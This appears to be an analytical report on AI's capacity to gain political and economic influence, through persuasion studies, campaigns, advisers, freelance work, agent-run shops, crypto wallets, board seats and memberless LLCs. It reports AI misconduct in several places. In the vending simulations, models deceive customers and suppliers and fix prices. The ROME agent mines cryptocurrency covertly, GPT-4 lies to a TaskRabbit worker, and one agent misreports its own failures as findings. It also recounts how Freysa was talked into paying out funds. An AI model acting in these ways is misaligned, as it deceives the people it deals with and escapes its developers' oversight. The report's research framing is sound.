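Influence over people is easier to measure than most kinds of power, because researchers can ask people what they think, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. The chatbots in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, so the results show how well AI can persuade people but not whether it would seek influence for itself.

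### Changing minds in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. Together, the models argued for positions on 707 issues. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

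On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, enough to take someone mildly against a proposal, at 40, to almost neutral. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o had about one and a half times the effect of reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The table shows how much various changes added to a model's effect, using the baselines in the accepted version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper.

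| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change (points) | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the model (predicted from the trend) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies, in freely available models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, in AI companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
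| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. When they used it to pick the replies of a small, freely available model, that model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. So a group without a large data centre could build a very persuasive AI, and safeguards at the leading companies wouldn't stop them.

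The small benefit from personal information is reassuring, since many people fear that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages. This conflicts with the British result, which probably deserves more weight because the British experiments were unusually large.

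The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under those settings, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

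However, people don't seem to have been persuaded by lies. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fact-checking would therefore be a weak defence against an AI that made only true claims and left out everything that supported the other side.

### Opinions about candidates

People's views of politicians they already know well are harder to change. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a companion study in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the gain for the favoured candidate at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later. They estimate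 that political advertising, by comparison, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. The corresponding gap in support for Trump was 2.2 points. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so it probably overstates the effect of one alone. The pro-Harris AI raised support for her by 2.1 points from people's earlier answers, and the pro-Trump AI raised support for him by 1.4 points.

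Such gaps were much larger in Canada and Poland, at roughly 6 to 10 points, perhaps because Americans had firmer opinions of their candidates. In Canada, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, which cut the gain for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. A warning could make people more sceptical, but voters outside an experiment can close the chat.

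### AI against human persuaders

Persuasion would give AI little political advantage if people were just as good at it, and until recently they seemed to be. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a video of a human advocate, both arguing for a more generous immigration policy, and found no distinguishable difference in how persuasive they were.

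Newer models were more persuasive than the campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 14. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14 points, compared with 6 for a video. The 6-point figure is an adjusted one from the earlier study, because a technical fault meant this study's viewers saw a blank page.

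The comparison with videos favours the chatbots, since the videos lasted a minute at most and a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to use facts did not reliably make it more persuasive. It made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive, so the best technique in the British experiments may not suit every model.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer contest by putting AI against people who could answer back. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

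| Who did the persuading | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

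The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The swarms of fake accounts that Schroeder and colleagues describe would lose most of this advantage in each conversation, because an account that has to pass as human can't send 300 words instantly. However, one system could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

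The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI would have to keep talking to people to have a lasting influence, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would build up a larger effect.

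These results are a poor guide to how much influence a trusted adviser could have. The participants talked to strangers for about 15 minutes, whereas an official might rely on the same assistant every day for years. Such long use could give the assistant far more influence than a stranger has, but it would also give the official time to notice bad advice.

### From opinions to actions

Political power depends on what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The study involved 14,779 UK adults and counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation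 with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their views, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies in the second experiment at getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act also worked well.

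The AI got most of its signatures from people who already supported the petition, although the opinions it changed were mostly those of people who didn't. An AI that wanted to defeat a bill limiting data centres might therefore do better to find the bill's existing opponents and get them to write to their legislators. This would be hard to condemn as manipulation, since the letters would express the writers' real opinions.

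Signing a petition takes little effort, and the evidence that AI can persuade people to take more demanding actions is weaker. Participants could also raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI increased the average number of clicks by only 2.3, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

AI did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give away their own money. In the contest with human persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the fundraisers' nor Claude's earlier persuasion had a detectable effect on donations.

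### How many votes a chatbot could move

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of them. If 3 in every 100 of those 500,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, 15,000 votes change hands. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin shifts by 30,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. That switching rate is somewhat high for the American experiment and low for the Canadian and Polish ones.

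| What changes | Net votes that switch | Change in the margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15,000 | 0.3 |
| The chatbot reaches 1% of voters | 3,000 | 0.06 |
| The chatbot reaches 20% of voters | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| A third of the effect lasts until election day | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Only 14% of the effect lasts | 2,100 | 0.04 |
| An equally persuasive rival chatbot reaches 4% of voters | 3,000 | 0.06 |
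| The chatbot reaches 20%, its rival reaches 10%, and a third of both effects lasts | 10,000 | 0.2 |

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, a margin of 0.24 points. A shift of 0.3 points towards Trump would have reversed the result, but a shift of 0.1 points would not. Getting a supporter to vote changes the margin half as much as persuading an opponent's voter to switch sides. If a chatbot persuaded 15,000 people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, the margin would change by only about 0.15 points.

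The hardest part is getting enough voters to talk to a chatbot for nine minutes without being paid. Half a million such conversations would take 75,000 hours, which is about a month's work for 450 people. A large campaign could already hire that many, so a lack of cheap labour has not held campaigns back. If only one voter in 50 agreed to talk, a chatbot that contacted all 10 million voters would talk to only 200,000, and the margin would change by 0.12 points.

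Field experiments on ordinary campaigning also give reason for caution. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They then ran nine more experiments and reached the same conclusion. AI conversations may be more effective than leaflets and phone calls, but paid surveys can't show how well those conversations would work amid everything else voters hear during a campaign.

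A popular AI assistant could reach many voters without having to seek them out. Suppose it discussed an election with 30% of 10 million voters and slightly favoured one candidate. If only 1 in 200 of the voters it spoke to switched to that candidate, 15,000 votes would change. In their study of human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build AI models could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. An AI with its own political goals could have the same opportunity if it hid its slant from its developer.

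### Advertising, fake accounts and lobbying

Campaigns have begun to use AI heavily, but people have chosen the candidates and messages. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about 90% of the ads. The increase is so large partly because the 2024 total was only about $60,000.

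Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, and others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reports that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. Disclosure may not protect voters much, because labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

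The spending shows how popular these ads are with campaigns, but not how many votes they changed. Conversations may matter more than ads. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to exchange texts with members of the public.

AI has also taken over some of the work of running fake accounts. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to manage more than 100 false personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote posts and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The operation's clients set the political aims. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found no post that had gone viral.

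University of Zurich researchers ran a field test on Reddit's Change My View forum, where people invite others to argue with them, without the users' consent. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, AI-run accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and some pretended to be trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. They decided not to publish after a public outcry. The forum attracts people who are willing to change their minds, so the result is weak evidence about voters in general. But it shows that AI can persuade people who haven't agreed to take part in an experiment.

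Legislators can't easily recognise AI-written letters either. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. They report in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that the response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower. However, a reply doesn't show that a letter changed a legislator's vote, and many offices answer every letter. The campaign against the Los Angeles appliance fees came closer to affecting a decision, but a human consultant ran it.

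In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had asked ChatGPT for the draft and revealed this after the vote. He had decided what the law should do, so ChatGPT had no influence over the city's policy. But the vote suggests that a legislature may not look closely at a bill that seems ordinary.

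### Officials who consult chatbots

Officials have started asking chatbots for advice as well as drafts. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

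These examples show that AI has the access to officials that the adviser route requires, but not that it has changed a policy. Kristersson used assistants from two companies and asked for second opinions, which suggests he was comparing their answers with other advice. Kyle's question about small businesses could matter more than it seems, because what a minister thinks causes a problem affects which solutions he considers. Researchers could learn more from how often officials reject a chatbot's advice, but ministers have little reason to tell them.

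### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Some politicians have presented AI as a public figure. *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI-led candidates and parties, reports that early examples were often symbolic, artistic or a form of protest, and that more recent ones include attempts to contest elections. Albania has given a chatbot the title of minister.

Diella began in January 2025 as an AI assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reports that the state's information technology agency built it using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister for public procurement, which covers the government's purchases of goods and services. He promised that it would take over decisions on public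 contracts in stages and make the contracts free of corruption.

A person remained legally in charge, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella addressed parliament that month as an animated woman in traditional dress, over the opposition's protests.

In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. By Diella's first anniversary in September, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged plot to rig bids, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people at the agency, not anything the chatbot did.

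Diella's public work in 2026 has been modest. In August, Rama asked it in public what it thought of its colleagues, just as the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, appeared, and it praised her experience in public service. The commentator Lutfi Dervishi mocked the exchange in *Ironia e Lutfi Dervishit* (2026). Diella has also presented a plan for centralised procurement in a video message (24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*), and Abc News' *Risitë e Diellës në e-Albania* announced new Diella features on the services website. Albanian Daily News' *Albania to Establish Ministry of Public Administration Next Week, Rama Says* (2026) reports that a human minister, Adea Pirdeni, held the anti-corruption post in October.

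A spokesperson or a help desk could do all of this, and it isn't clear that Diella has decided who should get even one contract. Its title seems to carry little power. Even if Diella did choose the winning bids, much of the power would belong to whoever wrote its instructions. A dishonest official could change how much weight it gave to price or experience, then blame the machine for the result.

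### Language and opinion

AI's effect on culture is the hardest to measure because there is no control group. Researchers can start with word choice, since chatbots use some words unusually often. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched millions of biomedical abstracts for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), they estimated that researchers had used AI on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

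This could simply mean that scientists let a chatbot edit their writing. But Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found some of the same words becoming more common in recorded talks (*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 2024). Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI helped write. If others had picked up the words themselves, chatbots were influencing their speech even when they weren't using one.

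AI writing assistants can influence people's opinions as well as their word choice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested sentences supporting one side, which they were free to reject. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that these people were more likely to argue for that side, and that their answers to a later survey also leaned towards it.

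Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so even a small bias could affect many opinions if it always pointed the same way. Biases in different companies' chatbots might partly cancel out, but the chatbots could also share a bias, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Lin and colleagues found a shared pattern when they asked 12 other models to argue for Harris and for Trump. Without being told to make inaccurate claims, every model was less accurate when arguing for Trump.

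## How far AI can earn money, run firms and sit on boards

On the economic view, an AI would start by doing paid work and end up directing assets. AI systems have made the most progress in paid work. A few have also run small shops, held cryptocurrency and joined company boards, though people could usually overrule them.

### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests how much online freelance work AI agents can do unaided. Its 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers, include animated advertisements, floor plans and small video games. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's work. The project counts as automated if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

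The projects were worth $143,991 in total, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. Many of the agents' failures were basic. Some agents handed in corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Newer agents have done far better. The July figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

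| Published | Model or agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. In the July tests each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work before delivery. But better tools can't easily explain why Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as two other recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this result alone shows that the model can do work no earlier model could.

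An agent that sells its work has to pay for the computing it uses, even on projects that clients reject. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and the projects paid about $600 on average. An agent that always spent the full $150 would break even if clients accepted a quarter of its work. Each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing at Fable 5's success rate, and about $360 at Fable 5.2's with the same budget. Actual costs would be lower, since agents often stop before they reach the limit, but earnings might be lower too, because the six projects that Manus completed were worth less than half the average. Even so, AI freelancing may well have gone from losing money to making it between July and November 2026. The profit might not last, since anyone can run more copies and undercut the price.

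Clients would also need to check what they were buying. One July project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, as people could see when they opened it. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. A client who left the checking to an AI might therefore pay for a lot of bad work.

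The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and the agents didn't have to find customers. Most jobs include a good deal of this kind of work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

AI does worse when it has to work out for itself what a good result would be. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements, but a manager would have sent back their work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at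 real work?*, found that neither of those newer models met the standard for employees. Employees have to pick up much of what they need to know from colleagues and past work, whereas freelancers get most of it in the brief.

An AI freelancer would also depend on whoever supplied its model. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls interrupted the July test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. An agent that used that model for paid work would have lost its income then too.

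### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs is a San Francisco start-up that IntuitionLabs describes as preparing for a future in which AI agents run entire businesses. Running a business means keeping track of stock, prices and promises for months, and the company tests whether agents can do this with a simulated vending machine. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on the money it has at the end.

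In the original version, from early 2025, agents often broke down. One decided that its business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as theft. Such breakdowns have become much rarer. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000 on average. Progress since then has been uneven. Agentpedia gives Fable 5's best final balance as $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than at the maximum setting.

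In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. That is still low for a year of trading, since Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy for a machine without competitors would bring in about $63,000.

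Some models earned money dishonestly. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, decided not to send it, and later counted the saving among its successes. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In the summer competition, the models agreed on prices after they learned that their machines would stand on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Distill Intelligence reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

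Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. A person given the same instructions in what was plainly a game might also have lied about a refund. The task set no limit on how much money the model should make, so a large balance isn't evidence of power-seeking. The cartels matter more, because Karnofsky's takeover scenario requires models that compete on behalf of their owners to cooperate with one another. Here the models cooperated only while it was profitable, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement almost at once.

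Pricing software may already have similar effects in real markets. The economists Stephanie Assad and Robert Clark, with colleagues, studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted it. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted the software. The extra profit came from drivers and went to the stations' owners. AI can therefore raise the profits of the firms that use it without gaining anything itself.

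### Real shops

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop, which sold snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the small shop for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes because an employee had asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. The shop's net worth fell from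 about $1,000 to under $800.

Claudius's strangest failure came on the night of 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's address in *The Simpsons*, and promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These false statements gained it nothing and look more like confusion than deceit.

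In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius had newer models, better records of its costs, and branches in New York and London. It also had an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. The boss helped less, since it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

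A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars within weeks. Journalists talked Claudius into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. When Seymour Cash tried to restore order, one journalist produced forged documents as proof that the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers, and the agents accepted them. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about an AI taking over a company, because in each of these shops people exploited the AI much more than it exploited them.

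Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. It leased a shop in San Francisco for an agent called Luna, which advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. It also opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, called Mona. Distill Intelligence puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (less than $5,000) and reports that Mona accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. Rent and wages would quickly use up that revenue. Luna's choices affect people's livelihoods, which gives it a small but real kind of economic power, although Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and could reverse any of those choices.

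### Wallets, and who owns the money

To hold money of its own, an AI would need somewhere to keep it. Banks open accounts for people and companies, but spending from a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its secret key. A program with the key can therefore spend the money whether or not the law regards the program as an owner.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey created in 2024, is the best-known case. It posted crude jokes and philosophy on X and asked for money so it could "escape". The investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet Ayrey had set up for it. A stranger then created a cryptocurrency based on one of its jokes, and people sent some of the coins to the wallet. The chatbot's posts helped push up the price, and within weeks the wallet's contents were worth more than $1 million on paper.

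Truth Terminal owned nothing, although news reports called it the first AI millionaire. Ayrey checked its posts before they went out, and people had to handle the wallet. He has since set up an organisation, the Truth Collective, to hold the money and other assets until governments recognise AIs as persons. If the organisation's managers spent the money on something Truth Terminal had never asked for, the chatbot couldn't sue them. The case shows that an AI can attract money by amusing people, without doing work that they would otherwise pay for.

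Freysa, an AI agent that anonymous developers released in November 2024, had more direct control. It held cryptocurrency that it was instructed never to send to anyone, and people paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded. The sender told Freysa that the function for paying out money was for receiving it, then offered a contribution, and Freysa sent them about $47,000. To keep a fortune, an AI would have to resist every trick of this kind from anyone who could message it.

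AI systems have also got people to do tasks for them. In 2023 testers working with OpenAI had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment. The testers had given it the goal and a way to contact the worker. In early 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people directly, but a *Wired* reporter who signed up found little there except promotional stunts for AI companies.

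Unlike these systems, an agent called ROME may have sought money on its own initiative. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers at Alibaba report that during training it used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its tasks. The researchers found out when their firewall raised an alert. Of the cases here, this one best fits the definition of power-seeking, because the agent put computing power to a use that its developers didn't intend. It could still have been a result of blind trial and error, though the financial loss to the chips' owner would be the same. An agent in training tries many commands, and some could happen to start a mining program.

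### Seats on boards

Announcements about AI on boards go back to 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board with a vote on investments. VITAL looked for patterns in data on biotechnology companies, such as their earlier funding and drug trial results. One of the first companies the firm backed with VITAL's help was Insilico Medicine, which later developed the drug rentosertib.

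VITAL was never legally a director. Dmitry Kaminskiy, a partner at the firm, later said that the board treated it as a member with observer status. The directors had agreed to make no investment that VITAL didn't support, which gave it something like a veto. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with saving the fund from overhyped projects that could have bankrupted it. But a veto over investments is weaker than the power to choose them, and the directors could have dropped the agreement at any time. At the time of the appointment, the roboticist Noel Sharkey dismissed it as publicity.

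The International Holding Company (IHC), a huge Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made a more modest claim in 2024 when it introduced Aiden Insight, a non-voting AI observer on its board. Aiden analyses IHC's data, assesses risks and answers questions during meetings. The Abu Dhabi technology firm G42 built it with Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both IHC and G42, so the appointment also advertised a related company's product.

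The strongest claim comes from Kazakhstan, where the sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The fund owns the national railway and much of the country's oil, gas and uranium industry, so even one vote could matter. Engineers trained SKAI on the fund's internal documents, including past board decisions.

SKAI's vote probably does not count in law, because Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons (human beings) to be directors. A board can still record a program's output as a vote in its minutes, but a court would probably not count it if the result were close. The government also owns the fund, and the prime minister chairs the board, so a railway that the government wanted would presumably go ahead even if SKAI opposed it. Like Diella's ministerial post in Albania, the seat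 seems to serve more as a promise of impartiality than as a transfer of power.

A board seat might not help a power-seeking AI much anyway. An AI director with one vote in ten would have less influence than an assistant that wrote the board papers for all ten directors, and would attract far more scrutiny. So titles such as VITAL's are a poor guide to how much AI affects what companies do.

### Shareholders' votes

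Shareholders elect directors, so an AI could affect a board without joining it by influencing how shareholders vote. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every proposal. For years many have relied on two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, which recommend how to vote.

In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages over $7 trillion, had stopped using these advisers for its votes in the United States. An internal AI system called Proxy IQ would gather information from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. The managers still decide how to vote, but they have many votes to cast within a few weeks each spring and must feel strong pressure to accept a reasonable recommendation.

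A single investor can change a close vote. Suppose 54% of shares support a director and 46% oppose her. If an investor with 5% changes sides, the director loses, 49% to 51%. JPMorgan alone would seldom have that effect, but several large investors might if they used systems built on the same model, because the systems could share a bias. The two advisory firms had a similar influence, and politicians and executives complained about it for years. Replacing them with separate AI systems could even make that influence less concentrated, if the systems really differed.

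This use of AI gets less attention than virtual board members, but it probably affects more companies. Proxy IQ still only advises the bank, which chose the system's aims and has a legal duty to vote in its clients' interests. If Proxy IQ began to favour directors who wanted to spend more on AI, somebody at the bank would have to spot a slight change across thousands of recommendations, most of which looked sensible.

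### Who can be a director

Company law is one of the clearest barriers to an AI gaining formal power. Some jurisdictions allow only human directors. Others also allow companies to be directors, but still require at least one human.

| Jurisdiction | Who can be a director |
|---|---|
| Delaware | Only natural persons |
| Germany (stock corporations) | Only natural persons with full legal capacity |
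| Australia | Only individuals aged 18 or over |
| Kazakhstan (joint-stock companies) | Only natural persons |
| United Kingdom | People or companies, but at least one director must be a natural person |
| Hong Kong (most private companies) | People or companies, but at least one director must be a natural person |
| France (public limited companies) | People or companies, but a company must name a person to represent it |

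Software fails all these tests because it is neither a natural person nor a company. The rules exist partly so that somebody can be held responsible for what a company does. A court can fine a director, ban her from running other companies or send her to prison, but none of these penalties would have much effect on a program. If an AI made a company's decisions and things went wrong, the human directors would be liable for letting it make them.

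The rules don't stop directors from following an AI's advice every time. A British court can hold someone liable as a "shadow director" if the board habitually acts on their instructions, but this applies only to people. The people who configured the AI might qualify if they used it to pass on their own wishes. If the AI had its own aims, there would be no shadow director to hold liable, only the directors who had stopped using their own judgment.

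### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could get much of what legal personhood offers without any change in the law. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

A founder would set up an LLC with herself as the only member and adopt an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. She would then give the company some money and resign. The company would have no members, but it would still exist as a legal person that could own property, make contracts and sue. The program would control the company without being a legal person itself.

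An LLC normally has to dissolve if it goes without members. Under the model law that a number of states have adopted, this happens after 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two companies and make each the sole member of the other before she left, so that both would have a member without needing a human one.

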